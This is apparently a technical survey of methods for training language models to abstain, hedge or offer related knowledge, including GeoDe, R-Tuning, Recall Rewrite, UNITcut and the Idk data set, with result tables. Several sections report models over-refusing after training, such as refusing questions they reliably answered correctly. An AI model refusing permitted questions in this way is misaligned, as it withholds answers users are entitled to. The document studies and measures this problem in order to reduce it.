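1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and train a probe on its hidden states to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
2. For each of the remaining questions, about 77,600 of them, measure how far its hidden state lies from the probe's dividing surface, and keep the quarter that lie farthest away.
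3. Fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to questions on the "right" side and to reply "I don't know" to those on the "wrong" side.

The dividing surface is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a hidden state **x**, the signed distance is

*d*(**x**) = (**w** · **x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖,

where training the probe sets **w** and *b*. The sign gives the side, and the size shows how clear-cut the case is. In one version the probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, and in another the state after the model has written an answer.

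An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning, which labels questions by whether the model got them right and doesn't filter any out. The scores below are for the version that uses the question. Each combines two F1 scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong.

| Test set | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3 8B, GeoDe |
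|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe performed best on every test, though only by a small margin on two of the Qwen3 tests. The models were trained only on TriviaQA, so the results on the other three datasets show that the benefit carries over to new questions.

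Further tests support the explanation about borderline labels. Training Qwen3 on the quarter of questions nearest the surface gave a TriviaQA score of 73.2, compared with 74.6 for a quarter from the middle and 77.6 for the farthest quarter. Among the tenth of questions nearest the surface, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Filtering out too many questions lowers the score, however, as keeping only the farthest 6.25% cut it to 68.1.

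It is less clear that the geometry matters. An and colleagues also tried a plain filter, in which they asked the model each question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. This filter scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, slightly below GeoDe's question version (77.6 and 61.6) but no lower than the version that uses the answer (75.6 and 60.0). Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping borderline questions, however they are found. The probe's advantage is that it doesn't need ten answers to every question.

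GeoDe training with the answer version led the model to make far fewer errors, but also to abstain on many questions that it could have answered from a supplied passage. When An and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the untrained model got 71.2% of questions right and 28.8% wrong. After training, it got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong.

The methods were also tested on three sets of unanswerable questions. After GeoDe training, Qwen3 abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities and 88.3% of those from SelfAware, compared with 78.2% and 82.6% after R-Tuning. Without either kind of training, it abstained on 85.9% and 74.4% when told to do so if unsure. On questions with false premises, GeoDe and R-Tuning scored almost the same. Because every question in these sets was unanswerable, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The largest model in any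 of the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and all the experiments used short-answer questions.

GeoDe is awkward for a policy with three classes because it discards the questions near the surface, which could make up the third class. Such a question is a bad example of both "answer" and "abstain", but it may be a good example of when to hedge or offer related facts. An and colleagues did not test this. A developer also can't assume that every question near the surface is uncertain, because a probe can fail to separate questions the model reliably gets right from ones it reliably gets wrong. It would be safer to sample several answers to each question near the surface and keep the questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

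### A map of 791,060 facts

If models had the same gaps in knowledge, developers could share lists of unknown questions and save much of this work. Aijaz and colleagues tested this idea on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about each fact in Arabic and in English, and labelled every fact for every model. The project used nearly 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

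Most of the facts were unknown to each model. The share ranged from 67% to 93%, depending on the model and the language, and was at least 58% for every model even among the tenth of facts with the most-read articles. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters within Google's Gemma 4 family nearly doubled the share of known facts in Arabic, from 6.5% to 12.9%, but left 83% unknown.

Aijaz and colleagues measured the overlap in what two models didn't know by dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was between 0.75 and 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The paper's title comes from this contrast, but much of the contrast would arise by chance. Two models that each missed a random 90% of facts would have an overlap of 0.82 for unknown facts and only about 0.05 for known ones. They also corrected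 for chance, and found that the overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known facts. Relative to chance, then, the models had more in common in the facts they knew.

The raw overlap is still useful for labelling what a new model knows. Facts on one model's unknown list were also unknown to a model from another family 76–99% of the time, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that every fact was unknown. A borrowed list of obscure facts is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for unknown questions, but borrowing a list of known questions is not reasonable, because too many of them will be unknown or uncertain for the new model. All the facts came from one culture and one encyclopedia, so the figures may be quite different for, say, medicine or popular music.

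### Looking in the training data

All these methods judge knowledge by the model's behaviour or its internal states. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, instead checked the model's training text. They used TriviaQA questions and Pythia-12B, an older model whose training text is public. For each question, they searched that text for documents containing both the question's key names and its answer. Another language model then judged whether each document, up to a limit of 100, gave enough information to answer the question. If none did, they checked the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. If none of those did either, they concluded that the answer was not in the training text. Human annotators agreed with the judging model 82.8% of the time and with one another 89.5%.

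Kusuma and colleagues then examined a rule from earlier work, which treats a model as lacking the answer to a question unless it answers correctly every time. Of the questions the model failed under this rule, 94.7% had an answer in the training text. They conclude that the rule detects inconsistency rather than missing knowledge. But the same share of all the questions in their test set, 10,672 of 11,266, had an answer in the training text. The result may show little more than that Pythia was trained on the answers to nearly all the questions and could seldom give them reliably.

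The disagreement is partly about what "know" means. Finding a fact in the training text shows that the model had a chance to learn it, but the model may still be unable to produce it when asked. What the model can produce matters more for choosing a reply. Still, searching the training text can show which failures better prompting or more reasoning might fix, and which are hopeless because the answer was never in the text.

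Kusuma and colleagues also turned the search into a question-answering system. It finds passages in the training text, uses a trained classifier to judge whether they contain the answer, and replies "I don't know" if they do not. Its F1 score was 58.6%, against 40.1% for the best method that relied on the model's memory. Passages alone raised the untrained model's score from 30.8% to 40.0%, so much of the gain comes from giving the model something to read, which any search would do. The probabilities that Pythia gave its answers were nearly the same whether or not the fact was in its training text, so a developer could not have replaced the search with a cut-off on those probabilities. Few others can use the method, because most companies do not publish their training data.

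### Errors that more samples don't fix

Repeated sampling averages out random luck, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses that are systematic. A model asked where an obscure person with a French name was born may say "France" every time and usually be right, without having learned anything about that person. The question will be labeled "known", and the model may then learn that a familiar-looking name is reason enough to answer. Questions with only a few possible answers have a similar problem, because a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, which puts them in the middle band. Questions with many plausible answers are safer, and asking for the same fact in reverse, as Calderon and colleagues did, catches some of the remaining lucky guesses.

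The wording of a question also affects how often the model answers correctly. SliCK varies the examples placed before a question, but not the question itself. Suppose the chatbot names Oasis ten times out of ten under one wording and never under another. Its average is 50%, the same as if it were right half the time under both, but here rephrasing the question would be enough to get the right answer. Developers can tell the two cases apart only if they record the success rate for each wording separately. For the same reason, a hundred samples of one wording can be less informative than ten samples of each of ten wordings, even though both count as a hundred samples in the binomial table.

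The hardest questions to sort are those the model consistently answers wrong. If a chatbot says ten times out of ten that Sydney is the capital of Australia, semantic entropy is zero and every method based on agreement will classify the question as known. Grading against a reference answer puts it with the unknown questions, provided the reference is right. But the model's internal representation of the question may look just like that of a known one, so training the model to say "I don't know" here could make it doubt correct answers too. Using both agreement and grading identifies these questions, and the developer can then leave them out of training or correct the fact. The training method FAITH similarly uses two measures to sort questions into knowledge states.

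Even a correct label applies only to a particular model used in a particular way. Gemma 4 12B knew 6.5% of the facts in Aijaz and colleagues' collection when they asked in Arabic and 10.0% when they asked in English. Letting it reason first raised the Arabic figure to 9.0%. Developers should therefore label questions in the same language and with the same reasoning setting that users will have. The labels also become outdated as training changes the model.

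## Writing the training answers, including replies that offer related knowledge

Once developers have sorted their questions, they need a target reply for each one, which the model learns to imitate during fine-tuning. If the targets contain details the model has never learned, it may learn to supply such details even when it has to make them up. Each target must therefore suit its class of question and contain only facts that the model can recall.

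### Plain answers to known questions

The target for a known question is just the answer, such as "Au." Adding "I think" would teach the model to hedge on answers it always gets right, and users would soon have no reason to take its hedges seriously. For short questions, developers can reuse the correct answers the model gave during sampling. Longer answers are harder, because a human writer will often include details the model doesn't know.

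Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of those details. They split human-written answers into single claims and estimated the model's uncertainty about each one with claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each word of a claim, they looked at the words the model might have written there and calculated

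CCP(word) = *P*(words that keep the meaning) / *P*(words that keep or contradict the meaning).

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values. For example, for the last word of "The Boardwalk was in Manchester", the model might give "Manchester" a probability of 80%, "Liverpool" 10% and "the" 10%. The calculation excludes "the" because it neither keeps nor contradicts the claim's meaning, so the CCP is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. If every other word has a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.11.

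Wu and colleagues marked the most uncertain quarter of the claims in each data set. In their method UNITcut, a second language model rewrites each answer without the marked claims before training. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on long answers from seven subject areas, the share of true claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 50.2% to 70.5%. The biographies also became less informative. Their score fell from 15.6 to 10.0 out of 100 when GPT-4o compared them with a baseline model's, ignoring whether the claims were true. Truthfulness improved in all 16 combinations of model and training data, though the larger Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the same set of answers, gained only 4.9 points on biographies.

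Marking a fixed quarter of the claims is crude, since it removes the same share however much the model knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested each claim separately. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has three stages:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each human-written answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires factual knowledge.
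2. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
3. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

They ran this on 3,467 crowd-written answers for about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees. It kept 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. One removed claim, that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, is true, but the base model answered 27% all ten times. That number is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer still explains what dark matter is but leaves out the 85% figure.

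Becker and colleagues then compared several ways of preparing the training answers. They asked each trained model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages in the table exclude refusals.

| Training answers | True claims, biographies | True claims, other subjects | Number of true claims, both sets | Refusals, biographies / other |
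|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 76.6% | 13,120 | 4 / 2 |
| The model's own answers, unchecked (FLAME) | 34.0% | 73.0% | 12,948 | 6 / 6 |
| The model's own answers, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 42.3% | 80.1% | 11,505 | 6 / 1 |
| Human answers without uncertain claims (UNITcut) | 45.1% | 81.2% | 13,154 | 3 / 0 |
| Human answers without unrecalled claims (Recall Rewrite) | 56.2% | 84.2% | 8,718 | 252 / 55 |

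Recall Rewrite was the most accurate method largely because the model refused to write half the biographies. Most of those refusals were reasonable, because for 224 of the 252 people it refused to write about, the model trained on the original answers got fewer than 40% of its claims right. That model got at least 70% right for only one of them. When both models wrote a biography, the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, compared with 14.7 true and 15.6 false for the model trained on the original answers. UNITcut is the better choice for a developer who wants fewer errors without losing true information.

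Another experiment is more relevant to a policy with several kinds of reply. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same 302 refusals and the same number of answers, and varied only the share of known claims in the answers. When every factual claim was known, the trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were known it refused 13, and when none were known it refused 4. Since the refusals in the training data were identical, the model seems to have learned from the other answers whether to answer when it lacks the facts. The result comes from one small model, and the answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter. Still, it suggests that developers can't just add well-written admissions of ignorance to a training set and leave the remaining answers unchecked.

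The rewriting had little effect on general ability. The average score on tests of coding, maths, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The drop in instruction following came entirely from 30 refusals among 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing.

### Naming the gap in unknown questions

For an unknown question, the target reply should name the missing fact: "I don't know Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth." This shows that the model understood the question, which a bare "I don't know" does not. If there is an obvious place to find the fact, the reply can mention it.

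The refusal that Becker and colleagues used, "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information", is a poor example to follow here. It doesn't identify the missing information, and a user could easily think the question left something out. GPT-5-mini also used it too freely. One question stated that all pizzas are food and that the user had eaten no food that day, then asked whether the user had eaten any pizza. The human answer was "No", and GPT-5-mini replaced it with the refusal even though the rewriting process had removed no claims from it. In 114 of the 302 refusals, at most a quarter of the factual claims had been removed, and 64 of those 114 answers contained code. Becker and colleagues suggest never refusing when no claims were removed. A stricter rule would be to refuse only when the missing claim is the answer itself.

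An abstention has to be even more explicit in the systems that *EARS* (2026) deals with, where a coordinator passes tasks to specialised models. It has to identify why the model stopped and what the coordinator can do next. A fuller reply need not lower a model's score on abstention tests. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), for example, an explanation of why the model can't answer counts as an abstention.

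Large developers have begun to produce abstention data in bulk. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describe their process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters:

1. Collect passages from public sources, and have a language model write six question–answer pairs about each, with a supporting quote for every answer.
2. Filter out badly formed questions, allow up to two rewrites, and check each answer against its passage.
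3. Have a language model review each question and replace the answer with "[IDK]" if it depends on a particular source or on an unstated date. A product's calorie count and a current policy are examples. General facts and dated historical facts keep their answers.
4. Generate four attempts at each question with a prompt that permits abstention. Keep the attempts that are fully correct or abstain, and discard the rest.

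Many of the "[IDK]" questions can't be answered as asked because they omit a date or a version. A better target answer would name the missing detail, for example that the calorie count depends on the country and the recipe. The review in step 3 also isn't based on what any model knows, so only the attempts in step 4 can reflect gaps in a model's knowledge.

Step 4 can put uncertain questions into training as known ones. If the model names Oasis 60% of the time, names another band otherwise and never abstains, at least one of its four attempts will be right 97% of the time. The filter then keeps only the "Oasis" replies, even though the model gets the question wrong 40% of the time. If the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes abstains, both replies stay in the data. The K2 Team intend this to teach the model when to answer. An and colleagues got better results by dropping borderline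 questions, which suggests that conflicting targets can do harm, although their abstentions came from labels and not from the model's own attempts. A developer could avoid both problems by sorting the questions first and writing one kind of target for each class.

### Explaining why a question has no answer

The training answer for an unanswerable question should identify what is wrong with the question. If a user asks which stock will be the top performer in ten years, the model should explain that future prices depend on events nobody can foresee, and it might offer to discuss how investors assess companies over long periods. The main difficulty is producing thousands of these explanations, because a model has to recognize that a question is faulty before it can explain why.

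Self-Align, the training method from *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, creates unanswerable questions by adding faults to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions as examples, five for each of four types: incomplete, about the future, based on a false premise, and ambiguous. One pair turns "Who was the first astronaut to land on the moon?" into the same question about the sun. A model used these examples to rewrite 5,568 ordinary questions into unanswerable ones. The researchers then gave it the original question and the type of fault, and told it to explain the fault and avoid an exact answer. The training data included only the unanswerable question and the explanation, so the model had to learn to find the fault on its own.

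Rewriting sometimes failed. One supposedly incomplete question asked whom Marion Bartoli beat in the Wimbledon final, but the opponent's name was still in the text. To catch such cases, the model scored each new question and reply from 0 to 100 on how much they differed from the original pair, and the researchers kept only pairs that scored above 80. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on these pairs and repeated the process for three rounds.

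Human judges rated replies from one of them, Vicuna, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Replies | Honesty | Comprehensibility | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna before training | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna with a hint that the question may be unanswerable | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna after Self-Align | 1.38 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Sample of 160 training replies | 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.30 |

"Comprehensibility" here means how well the model seems to understand the question. The trained model's replies came close to the training replies in helpfulness but not in honesty. The averages also combine very different results for each type of question. Helpfulness rose from 0.10 to 1.30 on incomplete questions, but only from 0.03 to 0.40 on ambiguous ones. On questions about the future, it was already 1.88 before training and rose to 1.95. In a separate check with GPT-4 as the judge, replies to ordinary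 questions showed almost no change.

Replies that offer extra information can introduce errors even when they answer the question correctly. The judges' guidelines include a sample reply that deserves full marks for honesty, about the first animal to set foot on the Moon. It correctly states that no animal has done so, but adds that the first living beings to travel there were fruit flies and worms aboard Apollo 11 in 1969. That is wrong, since Apollo 8 had already carried three astronauts around the Moon in 1968. Whoever wrote the guidelines evidently didn't notice the mistake.

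### Building a related-knowledge reply

There appears to be no published study that trains related-knowledge replies as a separate class. The closest experiments train the model to guess as a middle option between answering and refusing. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) fine-tuned a video model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to answer, guess or refuse. After training, 89.5% of its definite answers were right, up from 82.3%, and 69.8% of its guesses were right. A version trained only to answer or refuse also refused questions that gave enough clues for a guess, and only 55.7% of its refusals were on unanswerable questions. These results show that a third kind of reply can be useful, but the one tested was a hedged answer based on evidence in a video instead of the model's memory.

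UNITref, another method from Wu and colleagues, is closer in form. It keeps the full human-written answer and adds a "reflection" at the end that lists the claims the model is unsure of. In their example, an answer about Paris ends with a note that the model isn't too sure about the Palace of Versailles or the population. For the Boardwalk question, the reply might guess Oasis, describe the club, and then list the band's name as uncertain, so the user knows what to check.

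This format preserves all the information in the original answers, and developers don't have to rewrite anything. But a user who stops reading early will miss the warning. The answer also still contains claims the model doesn't know, and training on this kind of material made models less truthful in the UNITcut experiments. A related-knowledge reply puts the admission that the model doesn't know first and leaves out the guess.

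Developers can build such replies by combining steps from published methods with some new ones. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the model several times to write what it knows about the subject, and split the text into single claims. | Published: Evidence Rewrite |
| 2. Probe each claim with several questions, and keep the claims that the model recalls consistently. | Published: Recall Rewrite |
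| 3. Check the surviving claims against a source such as Wikipedia. | Published: Evidence Rewrite. Proposed: using it together with step 2 |
| 4. Remove claims that state or imply an answer to the question. | Proposed |
| 5. Remove claims that would not help the user find the answer or narrow it down. | Proposed |
| 6. Write a new reply that first admits what is uncertain and then gives two or three of the remaining facts. | Published: composing a reply from checked claims. Proposed: the opening admission |
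| 7. If no useful fact remains, use a plain admission. | Published: refusing when too little is left. Proposed: naming the gap |

**Drawing out the facts.** Asking the model for more than one draft helps. In Evidence Rewrite, the model writes a short answer and then a longer, more detailed one. Without the second draft, the trained model made a third fewer true claims in its biographies (2,453 instead of 3,663), and a smaller share of its claims were true.

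Each claim in these training answers needs two checks because the model writes the claims itself. The first check compares the claim with a source and removes it if it is false, since a model can consistently repeat a false claim. The second tests whether the model reliably recalls the claim, because training on a claim that it got right by luck would teach it to state facts that it usually gets wrong. Recall Rewrite needs only the second check because it starts from human-written answers.

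For this purpose, the recall test should probably be stricter than the published version. The table below shows how often a claim would pass, assuming that the ten answers are independent and every wrong answer contradicts the claim. The columns differ in how many of the five questions may get a contradicting answer.

| How often the model gets the claim right | Limit of two (Recall Rewrite) | Limit of one | None allowed |
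|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 75% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 95% | 76% | 35% |
| 95% | 99% | 92% | 60% |

With a limit of two, the claim that the band was Oasis would pass a quarter of the time. Three-quarters of the claims that the model gets right only 80% of the time would also pass, though 80% is below the break-even point of about 83% in the earlier example. A limit of one keeps most of the very reliable claims and excludes more of the less reliable ones. Losing some good facts does little harm, because a reply needs only two or three.

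Badly worded questions also distort the test. One of Becker and colleagues' claims was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. The model gave the right year nine times out of ten but named the wrong city three times, so the claim failed, even though the year was the only information the claim added. Each question should ask for one thing. Becker and colleagues also found that no answers contradicted 19.2% of the removed claims, but too few clearly supported them.

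**Removing hints.** A true fact that the model reliably recalls can still hint at an answer the model can only guess. In Becker and colleagues' data, one user quoted some lyrics and asked which song they came from. The human answer was "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the model named "Beautiful Day" by U2 all ten times. The claim that "Dear Prudence" is a Beatles song passed the recall test, because the model also confirmed it all ten times. Including that claim in the reply would teach the model to name a song it could not identify. If the facts came from the model's own drafts, the reply might instead mention that U2 released "Beautiful Day" in 2000, which is true but which any reader would take as the answer.

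A developer can check for hints by showing another model the question and the draft reply, and asking which answer the writer seems to favour, with "none" as an option. If the model picks an answer, the developer removes facts until it picks "none". People should also read a sample, because a model that can already answer the question may pick that answer even when the reply contains no hint.

The surviving facts may help the model recall the answer. Before using a related-knowledge reply, the developer can put these facts before the question and sample ten more answers. If nine or ten are now right, the model only needed to reason first, and a better training answer gives the facts and then the answer. This step is also a proposal, prompted by Calderon and colleagues' results with reasoning.

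**Writing the reply.** It is safer to compose the text from the surviving facts than to cut sentences out of a longer answer. In one of Becker and colleagues' rewrites, GPT-5-mini removed a song's title and artist but left a question asking whether the user wanted to know more about "the song". For the Boardwalk, a good target might be:

> I'm not sure which band that was. The Boardwalk was a music club on Little Peter Street in the late 1980s and 1990s, and local bands also rehearsed in the building. Gig listings from those years would be a good place to check.

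The first sentence identifies the gap. The location and dates help the user search, and nothing points to a particular band. A bad target might be:

> The Boardwalk was a well-known venue in Manchester that opened in 1979. Two brothers famous for quarrelling started out there and later filled stadiums.

This reply never admits doubt. If the model gave the opening date in only three of ten samples, the date should have failed the recall test. The remark about the city's musical history is true but useless. The quarrelsome brothers are Liam and Noel Gallagher, so the reply is implicitly guessing Oasis. This is worse than "I think it was Oasis" because it is just as likely to be wrong but doesn't tell the reader that the model is unsure.

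The same steps will often produce an answer that only says the model doesn't know. For a question about Kalai's birthday, step 5 would remove Kalai's field and employer, so that the model doesn't learn to attach a short biography to every "I don't know".

The admission has to be accurate too. If a model names Oasis six times in ten, it can truthfully say "I'm not sure which band that was" but not "I have no idea." Some users would prefer to hear the guess, so a developer could add an offer to name the most likely band if the user wants one. The developer would need a separate test to find out whether users prefer this, or benefit from related knowledge at all.

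The fees for building these replies would be modest. Becker and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per factual claim. At that rate, checking ten facts for each of 10,000 uncertain questions would cost about $110. Sampling the base model and checking sources would add to that, and human review would probably cost far more. A developer could also write a few hundred replies this way, then use preference training or rewards to teach the model which additions are useful.

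## Supervised fine-tuning and the problem of refusing too much

Once every question has a target answer, the developer can start fine-tuning. The model reads a question and assigns a probability to each word of the target, and training adjusts its parameters to make those words more likely. In symbols, training minimises

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | question and earlier words),

where *wᵢ* is the *i*th of the target's *T* words. Nothing in this formula refers to knowledge. "Au" and "I don't know" are both just words to imitate, so the model has to infer from the examples which questions call for which reply. If it infers too broad a rule, such as refusing anything about obscure places, it will also refuse questions it could have answered.

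### R-Tuning, the original recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, published the recipe that most later work builds on:

1. Ask the model each training question once, and compare its answer with the reference answer.
2. Put the questions it got right in one set and those it got wrong in another.
3. Change the targets. Each target gives the reference answer, then asks whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" for the first set or "I am unsure" for the second.
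4. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

If the chatbot names the wrong band in its one attempt at the Boardwalk question, its training target becomes "Oasis" followed by "I am unsure", which is closer to a hedged answer than to an abstention. The drawback is that this also trains the model to give answers it may not know. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. When later papers compare a new method with "R-Tuning", the name usually refers to this variant, with "I don't know" as the target.

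The R-Tuning paper fine-tuned three early open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on half the subjects in a data set and tested them on both halves. It measured average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident of are right. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the margins varied widely. On new subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the largest model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar subjects from ParaRel, a set of simple facts, the gain was always under half a point, and on new ParaRel subjects the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

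Zhang and colleagues also trained on five data sets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning again performed best, and they concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because HaluEval-QA takes its questions from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. The tuned models also refused 87–99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, though these sets cannot measure over-refusal.

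A model trained to refuse may stop refusing when the prompt changes. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which half the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

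### The Idk data set

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each TriviaQA question ten times, because a single attempt is a noisy test of knowledge. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and kept one of those answers as the training target. For every other question, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They used the resulting "Idk" ("I don't know") data set to compare several methods.

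In the table, a right refusal means refusing a question labelled unknown. DPO is a form of preference training, and PPO is a form of reinforcement learning. With "best of ten", a second model scores ten replies and picks one. With "adjustable caution", a number in the prompt sets how cautious the fine-tuned model should be.

| Method | Right answers | Right refusals | Total, TriviaQA | Total, Natural Questions |
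|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Supervised, adjustable caution | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Perfect sorting | 45% | 55% | 100% | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut wrong answers to 6% of the TriviaQA questions. But it also made the model refuse some questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. These refusals made up 19.2% of all the questions. Since the model had answered only 45% of the questions correctly every time, it was refusing 43% of the questions it knew best. DPO, PPO and best of ten recovered many of the lost answers, but all three scored below supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions, which the models had not trained on.

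Larger models sorted questions better, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached a total of 80.6% after the same supervised training. Training on labels made for a different model worked much worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained the small Llama on labels made for Baichuan2, another model of about the same size, it refused 81% of its known questions, and its total fell to 61.9%, lower than with prompting alone.

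### Alignment for Honesty

With a threshold of ten out of ten, the Boardwalk question counts as unknown. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also took ten answers per TriviaQA question from a Llama 2 chat model, but they counted a question as known if even one answer was right. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on 8,000 questions and defined three scores:

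- **Prudence** is the share of questions the model declines after training, among those it answered correctly neither before nor after.
- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of questions the model declines after training, among those it answered correctly before.
- **Honesty** is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness.

A model that never abstains scores 0, 0 and 50. The second column below shows what each method would teach the chatbot about the Boardwalk if six of its ten answers were right.

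| Method | Boardwalk target | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | None | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | "Oasis" | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | "About 60% confident", then "Oasis" | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | Moderate confidence in words, then "Oasis" | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | "Oasis" in six examples, an apology in four | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

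The most useful comparison for a policy with three classes is between Absolute and Confidence-Verb, which sort the questions the same way and differ only in wording. Adding a phrase about confidence raised prudence by 11 points and over-conservativeness by less than one, and accuracy rose too. This suggests that a model learns the boundary better when uncertain answers are worded differently from confident ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may also have risen because the extra words give the model more computation before it answers. They didn't check whether "60% confident" answers were right 60% of the time.

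Multisample had the best honesty score, but it teaches the model two replies to the same question and led to the most over-refusal. On Non-AmbigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from another source, it declined 24.4% of the questions the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 9.8% for Absolute. However, Absolute declined too few questions that the model could not have known the answers to. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, it declined 34.2%, compared with 87.3% for Confidence-Num. The training did little harm to other tasks, such as summaries and creative writing, where GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 and the two trained versions tested 8.61 and 8.56.

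Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they used Llama 2 models and short trivia questions. Later researchers filtered the training questions, as An and colleagues did by dropping borderline ones, and many moved from imitation to preferences and rewards. They also found faults in the scores. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, imagined a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and two retrained versions of it. Each version gets 30 right, but A gets 20 wrong and refuses 50, while B gets 15 wrong and refuses 55. B is better because it makes fewer errors, yet A has the higher honesty score (80.0 against 79.4). B loses points for refusing more of the questions the original model got right, and gains none for five that it has newly learned to answer.

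### Two conflicts that cause over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues traced over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. They illustrate the first, which they call static conflict, with a pair of airports. Asked which city each airport is in, a model answers "Chicago" for both Chicago O'Hare International Airport, which is correct, and Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is actually in Rockford. The usual method keeps "Chicago" as the target for O'Hare and changes the Rockford target to "I don't know". But the questions differ by one word and the model represents them almost identically, so training it to refuse the Rockford question also makes it more likely to refuse the O'Hare one.

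Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found independent evidence that this kind of error is hard to train away. They blocked a model's attention to the name in each question and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended heavily on the name. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" draws on a real link between Obama and the city. They called a wrong answer unassociated if the name mattered little, as when a model says that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

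They then trained models to refuse questions that had led to either associated or unassociated hallucinations, while still answering the ones they had gotten right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions behind unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of those behind associated ones, whose hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A model may therefore learn to abstain on obscure people but still make confident mistakes about famous ones, who probably come up more often in real use.

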